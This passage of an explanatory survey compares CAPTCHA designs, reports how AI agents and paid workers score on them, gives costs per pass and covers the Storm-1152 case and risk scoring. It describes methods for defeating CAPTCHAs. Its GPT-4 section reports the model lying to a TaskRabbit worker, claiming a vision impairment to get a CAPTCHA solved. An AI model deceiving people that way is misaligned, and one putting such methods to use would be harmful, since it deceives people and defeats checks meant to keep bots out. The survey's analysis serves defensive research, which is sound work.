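| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion blur | 62.5% | 90.9% | 25.0% | 87.0% |
| Stretching and warping | 37.5% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| Zoom blur | 25.0% | 81.8% | 25.0% | 65.2% |
| Impulse noise (stray dots) | 67.5% | 100% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Shot noise (grain) | 75.0% | 100% | 37.5% | 58.3% |
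| Snow | 75.0% | 100% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Speckle noise | 50.0% | 100% | 37.5% | 100% |

Snow and speckle noise look best for a website, since at the highest severity they cut the models' score to 37.5% and everyone in the study could still read the text. At that severity, zoom blur and the other two kinds of noise made the text unreadable for a third or more of the people. The participants were all aged 20 to 25, so older visitors would probably have more trouble.

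The models' scores are rough. Most are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that each is based on about eight answers, and the models appear to do better with warping at the highest severity than at medium. The overall decline is clearer. The models' average score fell from about 85% at the lowest severity to 34% at the highest, while people's fell from 99% to 81%.

That gap would not protect a site that allows retries, since three independent tries at 34% would succeed at least once about 71% of the time. Uppur and colleagues also tried Tesseract, a widely used program for reading printed text, but it scored about 0% even on the clean puzzles, so its results can't show the effect of the damage. They did not test a recogniser trained on damaged text, which an attacker could build by applying the same blur and noise to any number of known words. Recognisers trained on labelled puzzles beat most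 text CAPTCHAs before 2018, and there is no obvious reason snow would stop them.

Uppur and colleagues suggest that the same treatment might strengthen picture puzzles, but they did not test this idea. Google has already served noisy, distorted pictures in reCAPTCHA. According to Salman and Bicakci, the detector built by Hossen and colleagues still recognised 73% of the objects in such pictures after training on them. General models may be easier to disrupt. Halligan, the general solver from 2025, lost 15% to 50% of its success rate when testers added noise or distractions such as advertising banners.

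### Letters made of keyboard symbols

ASCII art is a picture made of typed characters, such as a large L made from a column of vertical bars above a row of underscores. People see the L and hardly notice the bars. *Bot or Human?* (2023) proposed using ASCII art to tell people from language models, with tasks such as picking out the drawings of cats or turning a drawing the right way up. GPT-4 did poorly, and the later GPT-4o could do only the simplest tasks.

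*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested newer models on random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits, drawn in more than 50 styles. Six models received the puzzles as typed text and solved none. Five of the six also received them as pictures. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 0.16%, while the other four, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, again scored 0%. The exact figure for Gemini is doubtful, since 0.16% is less than one of the 500 puzzles Chong generated, but the rate was clearly close to zero.

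The study reports no human pass rate for comparison. Chong assumes that most people can read the strings and offers only anecdotal evidence, so the study shows that the puzzles are hard for models but not that they are easy for people. Some ASCII lettering is quite ornate, and a visitor has to get up to 15 characters right.

The length of the strings also makes the models seem worse at reading the pictures than they were. On the pictures, Gemini's answers were on average 55% similar to the right ones. If it read each character correctly 55% of the time, it would get all 11 characters of a string right about once in 700 tries. At 90% per character, it would pass 31% of the time. The similarity score is only a loose guide to accuracy per character, but as with Asirra's cats and dogs, a moderate improvement could greatly raise the pass rate.

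Chong offers two explanations for the failures. A language model receives typed text as a sequence of chunks, each holding one or more characters, so it has trouble telling which symbols line up vertically. A vision model receives the whole layout but tends to respond to fine detail, and ASCII art is full of small, sharp edges unrelated to the large letter. More reasoning did not help in an example Chong tried, where Gemini 3 Pro spent over 145 seconds on a very simple puzzle and got one character right.

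Chong acknowledges that neither explanation means the puzzles will stay hard. A program can draw a new one in about a hundredth of a second, which helps websites but also lets attackers quickly produce labelled examples for training. If websites adopted the test, Chong expects that such training would eventually defeat it. Gao and colleagues' experiment supports this, since retraining the vision part of a model raised its score from 0% to about 90% on puzzles that had looked just as secure.

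## Puzzles built on motion, space and interaction

An unusual style of picture protects a website only until somebody trains a model on it, so some designers have changed the task instead. They choose tasks that people do intuitively and models do badly, such as seeing a shape that appears only while it moves, judging where light comes from, remembering how a die has turned, or dragging a piece into place. They hope these weaknesses come from how models process a scene and will therefore persist after further training.

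### Shapes that exist only in motion

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, made 451 videos in which every frame looks like random black and white dots. To hide a word, their program fills the letters with one pattern of dots, F, and the background with another, B, then slides the two patterns in opposite directions at speed v. At time t, the pixel at (x, y) shows F(x, y + vt) inside the letters and B(x, y − vt) outside them. People can see the word only when the video plays, because they group the dots that move together.

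Six people identified about 98% of the hidden words, objects and scenes. Every video model in the test scored 0%, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two smaller models still scored 0% after training on 400 of the videos. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' design, which extracts what is visible in each frame before comparing frames and so loses the movement of the dots.

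Other software can detect the movement, though. The researchers ran the videos through a classical program that estimates how each part of a picture moves, and drew the resulting outlines onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59%, and the score of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, rose to 52%. With the outlines, GPT-4o identified 83% of the hidden objects and 56% of the hidden words, but under 4% of the moving scenes, where the outlines were fragmented. Attackers could therefore often solve tests based on hidden words or objects by adding standard software.

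People need smooth motion too. Their accuracy fell from 96% at 30 frames per second to 59% at ten and 0% at one. Frame rate therefore matters in tests of browser agents, which often work from single screenshots taken seconds apart.

### Viewpoints, shadows and rotation

*Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) tested spatial reasoning with 1,050 multiple-choice puzzles of seven types. Visitors must judge directions, imagine another viewpoint, mentally rotate an object or picture several transformations in a row. People took a median of 2.1 seconds to work out the direction of the sun.

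A program generates the puzzles. It chooses settings such as the number of objects and their angles, builds a scene from them, and computes the right answer from the geometry, so nobody has to label the pictures. It makes wrong answers by altering the scene slightly, for example by using the wrong viewpoint. It then rejects any scene where objects intersect, the view is unclear or more than one answer would be right.

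The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, passed 31.0% of the time. Random guessing succeeds 21.4% of the time, so o4-mini had learned little about these scenes. The high guessing rate is also a problem, because a site that allowed three tries would let in 51% of programs that clicked at random. With three attempts, o4-mini passed at least once 56% of the time.

Kharlamova and colleagues argue that their test separates people from machines better than reCAPTCHA, since Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29% of their spatial puzzles and 55% of 150 reCAPTCHA puzzles. But six of the ten models, the weaker ones, did worse on reCAPTCHA, where a random guess almost never works. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, passed 21.5% of the spatial puzzles and 2.7% of the reCAPTCHA ones.

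The human pass rate is also unclear, because the paper gives 99.8% in one table and 89.5% in another. The second figure comes from 60 people who worked on 70 puzzles, with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Under the stated rule, a puzzle counts as passed if at least two people choose the right answer. This rule is generous: if ten people saw a puzzle and all of them guessed, at least two would be right about two-thirds of the time.

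### Twenty-seven new puzzles

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, which Liu and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the broadest attempt so far. Agents could already solve puzzles such as Bingo by breaking them into small, checkable steps, so the team looked for tasks that are hard to break up this way. The team sorted the weaknesses of current agents into five gaps.

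| Gap between people and agents | Families that target it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working out how a scene fits together | 12 | Find the options that do not match an object's reflection |
| Combining evidence over time | 10 | Type a word that is visible only in motion |
| Getting an exact count | 8 | Count the holes in a set of shapes |
| Keeping track of a changing state | 10 | Roll a die along a path and give the number on top |
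| Turning a decision into the right action | 7 | Drag pieces into place to complete a jigsaw |

A family is a type of puzzle, and many target two or three gaps. Liu and colleagues started with a larger pool of candidate families and built a working web page and about 20 sample puzzles for each. They kept a family only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of the samples and people passed more than 90% of ten puzzles. This left 27 families. Scripts generate and mark the puzzles in 25 of them, and people made the puzzles for the other two by hand.

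The full test has 519 puzzles. Each model worked in a real browser through Browser-Use, a program that sends the model a screenshot and a list of the page's interactive elements, then carries out the action the model chooses. People passed 98.8% and took 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 5.9%.

### Eight passes in 135

To save time and money, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset of 135 puzzles, with five from each family. Each pass therefore adds 20 percentage points to a family's score, and GPT-5.2 scored 0%, 20% or 40% on every family. Its overall score of 5.9% represents eight passes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 11%.

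The paper's listed cost of $3,122 for GPT-5.2 is an estimate for all 519 puzzles, so dividing it by the model's eight passes, which gives $390, overstates the cost of each pass. The project page gives Liu and colleagues' figure of $6.02 per puzzle, so the 135 attempts cost about $812, or roughly $100 per pass. The same calculation gives very different prices for the other models, with passes counted from their scores on each family.

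| Model | Puzzles attempted | Passes | Reported pass rate | Cost per pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 8 | 5.9% | about $100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | 3.2% | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | 3.0% | about $15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | 1.3% | $8.35 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 519 | 6 | 1.3% | $4.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 5 | 0.9% | $5.66 |

(The reported rates give every family equal weight, so they differ slightly from passes divided by puzzles.)

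Liu and colleagues call automated attacks on their puzzles "financially ruinous regardless of the compute budget allocated". That is fair for GPT-5.2, but an attacker would use Gemini 3 Flash. It passed just over half as often as GPT-5.2, but each pass cost 46 cents, about a two-hundredth as much. That is too expensive for comment spam but cheap for someone buying a ticket to resell at a profit of a hundred dollars. A site could raise the cost by limiting attempts, since Gemini 3 Flash needed about 37 for each success.

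Time may be a better barrier to automated solving than money. The models that reasoned the most took 16 to 77 minutes on some puzzles, although part of GPT-5.2's delay came from queues at OpenAI's servers. A five-minute limit would have stopped these attempts without troubling most people. Even the puzzle family that took people longest, matching views of a wireframe object, took them two minutes on average.

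Scores for single families come from too few puzzles to be reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 passed three of the five ordinary jigsaws (60%), the family that Liu and colleagues use as their example of the gap between decision and action. Its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even so, the other five models passed none, and a site that used only these jigsaws could have been badly exposed to Claude.

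Repeating a test can also change the result. In a separate comparison of agent programs, Claude Opus 4.5 passed two of the 135 puzzles with Browser-Use, half as many as in the main test. It passed six with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own agent, and none with CrewAI.

### What the selection did to the scores

Gemini 3 Flash was bound to score low because the families were chosen from those it failed, but this selection does not explain the whole result. The filter allowed any pass rate below 30%, and the average was about 3%. GPT-5.2 and Claude were not used in the selection and still failed nearly everything. However, models often share weaknesses, and a filter based on one model can admit a family that another model can sometimes solve, as happened with the jigsaws.

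The filter also affected the human results, since it removed families that people found hard. The people who scored 98.8% also had computing backgrounds and no time limit. Liu and colleagues later tested eight people from other backgrounds, who each tried one puzzle from every family and together passed 85.2%. A person in their eighties passed 66.7%, while two participants aged 10 to 20 with a primary school education passed 88.9% each.

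This second result is closer to what a public website could expect. Its average is below the 90% that the designers required of a family, and a site with that average would turn away about one visitor in seven at the first attempt. The families that hide things in moving dots also need large files. A jigsaw of this kind averages 9.2 megabytes and took people 72 seconds, and it would take longer on a poor mobile connection.

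### What the agents were able to see

Ten of the 27 families depend on motion, and several use the same opposed patterns of dots as *Time Blindness*. The agents received one screenshot per step. A shape visible only through motion does not appear in any screenshot, and even people scored 0% when Upadhyay and colleagues showed them such videos at one frame per second. The agents' failures on these families therefore reflect the limits of Browser-Use as much as those of the models. An attacker could record the page as video and use motion-tracking software, though the *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* study did not test such a solver.

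The missing motion does not explain the other failures. All eight of GPT-5.2's passes were on still pictures, where it passed about 9%, and it failed the remaining 77 still or click-based puzzles.

Browser-Use may have made some of those harder too. Zhang and colleagues, who built the CaptchaArena training set, point out that Browser-Use's actions often refer to numbered page elements instead of screen positions. They also note that every agent using it scored zero on six of the 18 puzzle types in MirrorCAPTCHA. Dragging was possible, though, since Claude completed three jigsaws through Browser-Use.

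### Why more reasoning barely helped

Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four reasoning settings. Its pass rate rose from 0.6% with almost no reasoning to 1.9%, 2.5% and 3.2% with an average of about 5,300, 12,900 and 18,500 tokens of written reasoning. They conclude that the agents have trouble mainly with looking and acting. In one jigsaw, the agent scrolled to the right part of the page and assessed the pieces, but pressed the submit button at the sixth step without dragging any of them.

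This explanation is plausible. A model cannot work out a word that appears in none of its screenshots, and thinking longer about a jigsaw does not help if the agent never moves a piece. But the experiment does show a small effect. The pass rate rose about fivefold, and the step from medium to high reasoning added as much as the step before it, so there is no clear sign that the gains had run out. Gemini 3 Flash was also the model used for selection, so puzzle families that it could solve by reasoning would probably have been excluded earlier.

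The team's other evidence is weaker. On older puzzles, an agent's success on each type correlated with how many steps it took and how much it reasoned. On the new families these correlations were close to zero. But most of these families had pass rates at or near 0%, so success hardly varied and any correlation would be hard to detect.

### Models from later in 2026

All six models in the test date from 2025, and newer models are better at some of the skills it measures. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, on remakes of 20 older puzzle types. These agents could click and drag at exact screen positions. GPT-5.4 put a dot in the right place 88.5% of the time, in a type of puzzle that no agent had passed a year earlier. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 70% of the rotation puzzles and 40% of the sliders, but only 22.5% of the puzzles that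 asked for the sum of several dice.

In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues reported in *HLL: Can agents cross humanity's last line of verification?* that eight leading models were still unreliable on interactive puzzles. Performance varied sharply by puzzle type, got worse on cluttered pages, and collapsed when a solution also had to include a valid record of the actions that led to it.

None of this gives a new score for the 27 families. If exact clicking has improved as much as the dot puzzle suggests, the families most at risk are those where the agent could see what to do but failed to do it. The motion families should hold up better against any agent that still works from screenshots.

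### Unlimited puzzles, unlimited training data

The main objection to all these designs is that the program generating their puzzles can also give an attacker endless training examples with correct answers. Liu and colleagues have published their generator. Hiding it would slow attackers down, but von Ahn's original definition requires a CAPTCHA to remain secure even when its generator is public.

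The objection is a particular problem for *Spatial CAPTCHA*. Kharlamova and colleagues attribute models' poor spatial reasoning largely to a shortage of training data, along with the design of their vision components. If a shortage of data is the cause, the CAPTCHA's own puzzles could help models learn to solve it. They list the puzzles' suitability for training as a feature of the benchmark, and suggest that people's answers to future versions could help models reason about space.

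People who build solvers already work this way. Wang and colleagues said a lack of large training sets had held trained solvers back, and generated their own puzzles to train CaptchaMind. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports testing a set of trained agents on 1,000 new puzzles from the same generator. In CaptchaArena, Zhang and colleagues first trained a small model on only 600 puzzles of each type. After this stage, the model passed 91.5% of new rotation puzzles, well ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

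Liu and colleagues reply that a generator lets a website vary its puzzles so quickly that memorised answers are of little use. They also argue that covering five gaps prevents a single strategy from working everywhere, and recommend changing the pictures periodically. These defences address attackers who store solutions but not those who train a model to do the task, since a model that has learned to rotate objects can rotate one it has never seen.

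New puzzle families are a better defence than new puzzles from an old family. Zhang and colleagues' model did far worse on unfamiliar types than on the types it was trained on. They also report that the agents from *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* did worse on some new types than the same models without the training. But inventing a family takes much more work than generating puzzles. Somebody has to think of a task, build it, and check that people can do it and current models can't, while an attacker may need only a few hundred examples.

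Liu and colleagues did not train a solver on the 27 families, so it is unknown how quickly one would learn them. Instead, they had Gemini 3 Pro read the code that generates and grades each family's puzzles and write a hint on how to solve them. Gemini 3 Flash then attempted all 519 puzzles with these hints. Its overall pass rate rose from 3.2% to 6.4%, but the whole gain came from the Red Dot family, in which the visitor has to click dots before they disappear. Its pass rate on Red Dot rose from 15% to 100%. On the other 26 families combined, it passed 13 puzzles with hints and 14 without.

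Training might improve a model's vision, whereas hints only tell it what to do, but the evidence for such improvement is mixed. Training on the 400 videos in *Time Blindness* did not help two models, yet Gao and colleagues taught a model to read one style of hidden text by retraining its vision component. Zhang and colleagues left that component unchanged, which may be one reason their model still put the dot in the wrong place four times in five. An attacker who retrained the vision component on thousands of examples, or simply added motion-tracking software, would be a harder test for the motion and depth puzzles.

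Red Dot also shows why a variety of puzzles gives limited protection. If a site picks among 27 families at random, a solver that can do only Red Dot passes about one puzzle in 27. But if the solver can request a different puzzle without penalty, as Plesner and colleagues' solver did on reCAPTCHA, it passes after 27 requests on average. To prevent this, the site has to count skipped puzzles as failures, or notice which family the bots are waiting for and remove it.

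## What a pass costs people, paid workers and machines

A harder puzzle makes each pass more expensive for an attacker, but visitors also take longer to solve it and fail more often. The attacker can always pay people to solve it instead.

### How long people take

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) inspected 200 of the most popular websites to find out which CAPTCHAs people encounter. They then paid 1,400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. The ten included picture puzzles, a slider, three kinds of distorted text and two games, such as turning an object to face the right way. The researchers compared the results with the fastest published attacks they could find.

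| CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | – | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose Labs games | 18–42 | – | – | – |

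Searles and colleagues take this as a sign that bots can beat people in both speed and accuracy, but they measured only the human figures themselves. The figures for programs come from separate studies, done in different years with different puzzles and different ways of counting a success. For distorted text, the speed comes from one paper and the accuracy from another, so the table does not show that any single program achieved both.

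Some of the human "accuracy" figures also don't measure accuracy. The 71–85% for the checkbox is the share of people whom Google let through without a picture puzzle, and the others had made no mistake. For distorted text, the figure is how often at least two of three people typed the same answer, which rose from 50–84% to 73–93% when the researchers ignored capitalization. The table is good evidence that programs could compete with people on several common tests, but not of how far ahead they were. On reCAPTCHA's pictures, programs and people were about equal.

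People's solving times depended on their age and on what they thought they were testing. In the main study, the half of participants who believed they were testing account forms took 26.7% longer on average than the half who knew they were testing CAPTCHAs. Solving time also rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, which would make a 70-year-old about 4.5 seconds slower than a 20-year-old.

In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) quit before the end, even though quitting meant losing their pay. That rate is a poor guide to how many customers a shop would lose, because filling in ten account forms is tedious even without CAPTCHAs, and a shopper wants to complete the purchase.

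A second study, *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), measured unpaid users who did not know they were being studied. It added reCAPTCHA v2 to a real service at the University of California, Irvine, where students created accounts and reset passwords. Over 13 months, 3,625 people completed 9,141 sessions, which took 3.53 seconds on average. About 80% of sessions needed only a click on the checkbox and averaged 1.85 seconds, while those with pictures averaged 10.3 seconds. People answered 93% of the picture puzzles correctly.

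These are probably close to the best results a public website could hope for, because the users were mostly young, many were on the campus network, and the researchers had chosen Google's easiest setting. Even so, first-year students seem to have received pictures in 38% of their sessions and final-year students in only 13%, though the researchers had to infer this from solving times. Both groups took about ten seconds when pictures appeared, so the first-years lost more time mainly because Google challenged them more often.

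Searles and colleagues estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, with 497 million on the old text version and 322 million on version 2. For both figures, they assume a volume of 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, based on a Google page from 2010, and hold it constant for over 13 years, so the total could be far too high or far too low. The time per session is much more certain, and at that rate 1,000 passes take visitors about 59 minutes in total.

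### Visitors who cannot see the puzzle

Neither study reported results by disability, and average times do not reflect blind visitors who cannot do the task at all. The usual alternative for them is a recording of spoken characters. In a 2010 study by Bursztein, Bethard and others, which Searles and colleagues cite, people took 28.4 seconds on average to solve an audio CAPTCHA and 9.8 seconds to solve a text one.

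An attacker can also choose the audio version. In 2017 a program called unCaptcha passed 85% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges in an average of 5.4 seconds, using Google's own speech recognition. A website that offers audio therefore has to defend two tests, and a solver needs to beat only the weaker one. Noisier recordings would be harder for the visitors who depend on them.

More recent evidence is thin. In a 2026 study of 50 people, 20 of them with visual impairments, Paul and colleagues compared reCAPTCHA v2 with their own test, which uses a heat-sensing camera. Participants were faster and more accurate with the camera test, and those with visual impairments did about as well on it as the others. The designers ran this comparison themselves, and 20 people cannot represent the range of visual impairments, let alone other disabilities. Still, a test without a puzzle removes the specific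 obstacle these visitors face.

### Who pays whom in the solving trade

A solving service sells the ability that a CAPTCHA tests for. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied this trade by becoming customers of eight services and registering as workers on two job sites. To avoid helping spammers by solving puzzles themselves, they sent each puzzle they received as workers back to the same service as paying customers.

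In a typical case, a spammer used a program that opened email accounts in bulk. When the program met a CAPTCHA, it forwarded the picture to a retailer, which charged the spammer $2 per thousand. The retailer's partner site showed the picture to a worker, who earned $1 per thousand. Some makers of spamming software earned a share for referring customers to the retailer. The owner of one service told Motoyama and colleagues that about half of its revenue was profit.

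The eight services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Seven got 86% to 89% of answers right, and the median answer arrived after 14 seconds. Competition had pushed wages down from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to $0.75, and sometimes $0.50, by 2010, as employers turned from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. At $0.75 per thousand and 14 seconds per puzzle, a worker would earn about 19 cents an hour, or a little more if some of that time was spent waiting. Krebs on Security (2012) found one job site that told its workers they could earn much more by recruiting others to solve puzzles for them.

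Paid workers also adapted to new puzzles. In December 2009, Microsoft began using Asirra on one of its sites. The test asked visitors to sort twelve photographs of cats and dogs. Within five weeks, a retailer was selling solutions at $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. Workers solved 46.5% of the Asirra puzzles correctly and took a median of 39 seconds, compared with 17 for ordinary puzzles. The slower puzzle raised attackers' costs, but it also took visitors more time.

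CAPTCHA-solving services were still hiring workers around 2021, when an investigator at the security company F5 took a job at one to see how it worked. Paul and colleagues report that current prices are stable at $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Wang and colleagues give a higher range, equivalent to $5 to $20 per thousand, but two of their three sources for it date from 2010. They also report that some services now combine workers with vision-language models, so the price may no longer depend on wages alone.

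### Microsoft's case against Storm-1152

Storm-1152 is Microsoft's name for a Vietnam-based group that sold CAPTCHA solutions and ready-made accounts. According to Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud*, the group created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale and earned millions of dollars. Its customers included gangs that used the accounts for ransomware, data theft and extortion. One of its solving sites operated openly, with customer support and online payment.

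The group's bots gathered CAPTCHA tokens in bulk, and the group sold them before they expired. It later used its own tokens to create accounts for resale. Arkose Labs, which worked with Microsoft on its CAPTCHA defences, concluded from the speed of the operation that the group relied on machine learning. Arkose was well placed to observe the attacks, but it is not neutral because it sells protection against them.

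On 7 December 2023 Microsoft obtained a court order in New York to seize the group's infrastructure in the United States. Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023) lists the targets as one site that sold accounts, three that sold CAPTCHA solutions, and the group's social media pages. Sign-up traffic then fell by about 60%. The group returned with a new site for solving Arkose's puzzles, and Microsoft filed a second suit in July 2024 to take over that site.

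Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* left open whether governments could make solving services more expensive or riskier to use. The later Storm-1152 case indicates that a court order can sharply cut the supply for a while, at least when a large seller keeps its servers within the court's jurisdiction.

Microsoft's figures also give a rough idea of what the accounts were worth. If the group had earned $7.5 million, that would be one cent for each account it created. At $1 to $4 per thousand, each CAPTCHA solution costs 0.1 to 0.4 cents, which leaves room for a profit even at one cent per account.

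### How GPT-4 came to hire a worker

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which the model asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. As Cox reported for Vice, the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was one and invent an excuse, so it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the CAPTCHA.

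Researchers had arranged much of the episode. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested GPT-4 before release, explains in *The TaskRabbit example* that people could help the model when it got stuck for seemingly trivial reasons. ARC wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond those of existing models. According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical commentary on ARC's documents, the researchers also supplied a debit card with $250 on it. At first, the model only had to get a worker to open an account with a solving service and send back the login details. It succeeded, and the question about robots did not come up in that first conversation.

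The test therefore showed that GPT-4 could write a persuasive lie to get a CAPTCHA solved, but not that it could have arranged the purchase without help. Models in 2026 depend less on human workers. Claude Mythos 5, for example, passed several visual tests on its own.

### Prices per thousand passes

The prices below come from different years and cover different puzzles, so they are a better guide to the scale of each cost than to small differences between costs.

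| Method | Price per thousand passes | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid workers, eight services | $1–20 | 2009–10 |
| Paid workers, recent range | $1–4 | reported in 2026 |
| Oedipus, using GPT-4 or Gemini | $30–130 | 2024 models |
| Halligan, using GPT-4o | $24 | 2025 solver |
| GPT-5 on easier puzzles | under $100 | late 2025 |
| Model on the attacker's own hardware | about $0.20–0.65 (estimate) | 2026 |

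The prices for Oedipus and Halligan, the two general solvers that guide a vision-language model through a puzzle, come from a comparison by Salman and Bicakci, who list them per hundred puzzles and describe Halligan's as the price of 100 solutions. If Halligan's price is instead for 100 attempts, a thousand passes would cost about $40, since Halligan passed 60.7% of its challenges. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 cost less than ten cents per success on the puzzles it handled well, but 10 to 100 times more on the hardest ones.

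Workers were thus several times cheaper than any of these solvers that run on pay-per-use commercial models. The gap has probably narrowed, because newer models cost less to run. Gemini 3 Flash cost about 1.2 cents per attempt on the 27 new puzzle families from early 2026, so a thousand passes would cost about $12 on a puzzle it always solved, half of Halligan's price.

Salman and Bicakci give running times but no price for models run on an attacker's own hardware. Their vision-language model needed 0.225 seconds per picture, or about two seconds for a grid of nine. The full solver used that model only when its faster detector was unsure, which cut the average time by about two-thirds. If a suitable processor rents for a dollar an hour, a thousand passes would cost about 65 cents with the vision-language model alone and 20 cents with the full solver. Page loading, internet connections and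 programmers' time would add to this.

Even so, the estimate reverses a 2010 calculation by Motoyama and colleagues, who assumed that a solver for one new type of text CAPTCHA would cost $10,000 to develop. The solver would have to pass 20 million puzzles to recover that sum, since workers were paid 50 cents per thousand, and the website would probably change the puzzle first. The service owner they interviewed had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time". Researchers have since published working models for the most common picture puzzles, which removes most of the development cost. An attacker facing an unfamiliar puzzle may still find it cheaper to pay people.

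### When a toll deters abuse

Motoyama and colleagues argue that a CAPTCHA costing a tenth of a cent to pass works more like a toll than a wall, because it reduces an attacker's profit on every account and stops attackers who would earn less than it costs.

One estimate put an email spammer's income at $0.00001 per message, so an account that costs a tenth of a cent to open pays for itself after 100 messages. If the email provider closes the account after 50, the spammer loses money. At $4 per thousand passes, the break-even point is 400 messages, and at Halligan's $24 it is 2,400. The price of a pass gives the provider time to detect abuse by other means, and cheaper solving shortens that time.

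This explains why a site may keep a CAPTCHA that programs can pass. *Dazed & Confused* concludes that reCAPTCHA v2 has "an immense cost and no security", but "no security" is an overstatement. Even a very low cost per pass may be enough to protect a small blog, though larger sites need further checks. By 2010 Google was sending text messages to verify some new accounts, usually after noticing several sign-ups from one internet address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand, then became hard to buy at any price.

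The time CAPTCHAs take from honest visitors is a stronger objection. People spend 59 minutes on 1,000 passes, which is worth about $7.35 at $7.50 an hour, the rate that Searles and colleagues use. An attacker can buy the same number for $1 to $4. If a shop has 99 customers for every bot, the test takes 73 cents' worth of customers' time for each bot and costs the bot's owner less than half a cent. The shop may still benefit overall if the test deters many other bots, but it is difficult to count how many stayed away. The shop also can't easily raise costs for attackers who hire workers, since a puzzle that takes a worker twice as long is likely to slow customers too.

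The cost of passing a CAPTCHA hardly matters when a single pass is worth a lot, as with concert tickets bought for resale. A ransomware gang that needs only a few working email accounts can also easily afford it. A ticket seller would probably gain more by limiting how many seats each payment card can buy, because that reduces what an attacker earns from each pass.

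## Judging the visitor's behaviour, browser and device

Many websites that use a CAPTCHA provider no longer show most visitors a puzzle. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, loaded the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one of the four main services on 35,786 of them. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which never shows a puzzle, accounted for 67% of these sites, the older reCAPTCHA v2 for 25%, Cloudflare's Turnstile for 5% and hCaptcha for 3%. The v3 figure may be too high, because sites often run v3 on every page but v2 only on sign-up and login forms, which the survey did not visit.

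### From grading answers to scoring visitors

Google gave up puzzles in stages. In the checkbox version of reCAPTCHA v2, the visitor clicks "I'm not a robot" while Google evaluates data collected in the background and shows a picture grid only if the data are inconclusive. Another version of v2 has no checkbox but can still show the grid. reCAPTCHA v3 has no checkbox or grid and gives the website a score for each visit.

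Turnstile also works without picture puzzles. According to United Nations University, it relies on browser fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its combination of technical traits, and on cryptographic puzzles that the browser solves by itself. It sends the website only a pass or fail result.

Providers made this change partly because puzzles drive customers away and partly because solving services had made puzzles easy to pass. Ousat and colleagues tested seven of these services, which passed the puzzle-based defences 100% of the time. They passed reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time on average, but that is still about one pass in every four attempts.

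Besides the visitor's mouse movements, timing and device, a risk score can take into account whether a program seems to be controlling the browser, the browser's history with the provider, and earlier abuse from the same internet address. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) points out that some of this analysis takes place on the provider's servers, where outside researchers can't observe it.

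The website doesn't receive the underlying data either. In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a broader product. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presents this product as protection for a web where AI agents carry out transactions. InfoQ (2026) reports that the product gives customers risk scores and reason codes, which are short labels explaining a score.

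The website then has to choose a threshold, and even a small error rate can affect many customers. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 visitors are bots, and its threshold catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of people. It will flag 90 bots and 198 people, so more than two-thirds of the flagged visitors are people. The shop can reduce the harm by asking low-scoring visitors to enter a code sent by email instead of turning them away.

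### Why private visitors look suspicious

On Ousat and colleagues' test sites, the results of reCAPTCHA v3 and invisible v2 depended strongly on whether the visitor had an established Google account and browser. Turnstile's results depended more on how a program was controlling the browser. Plesner and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that a real person's browsing history cut the number of puzzles their solver faced by about two-thirds.

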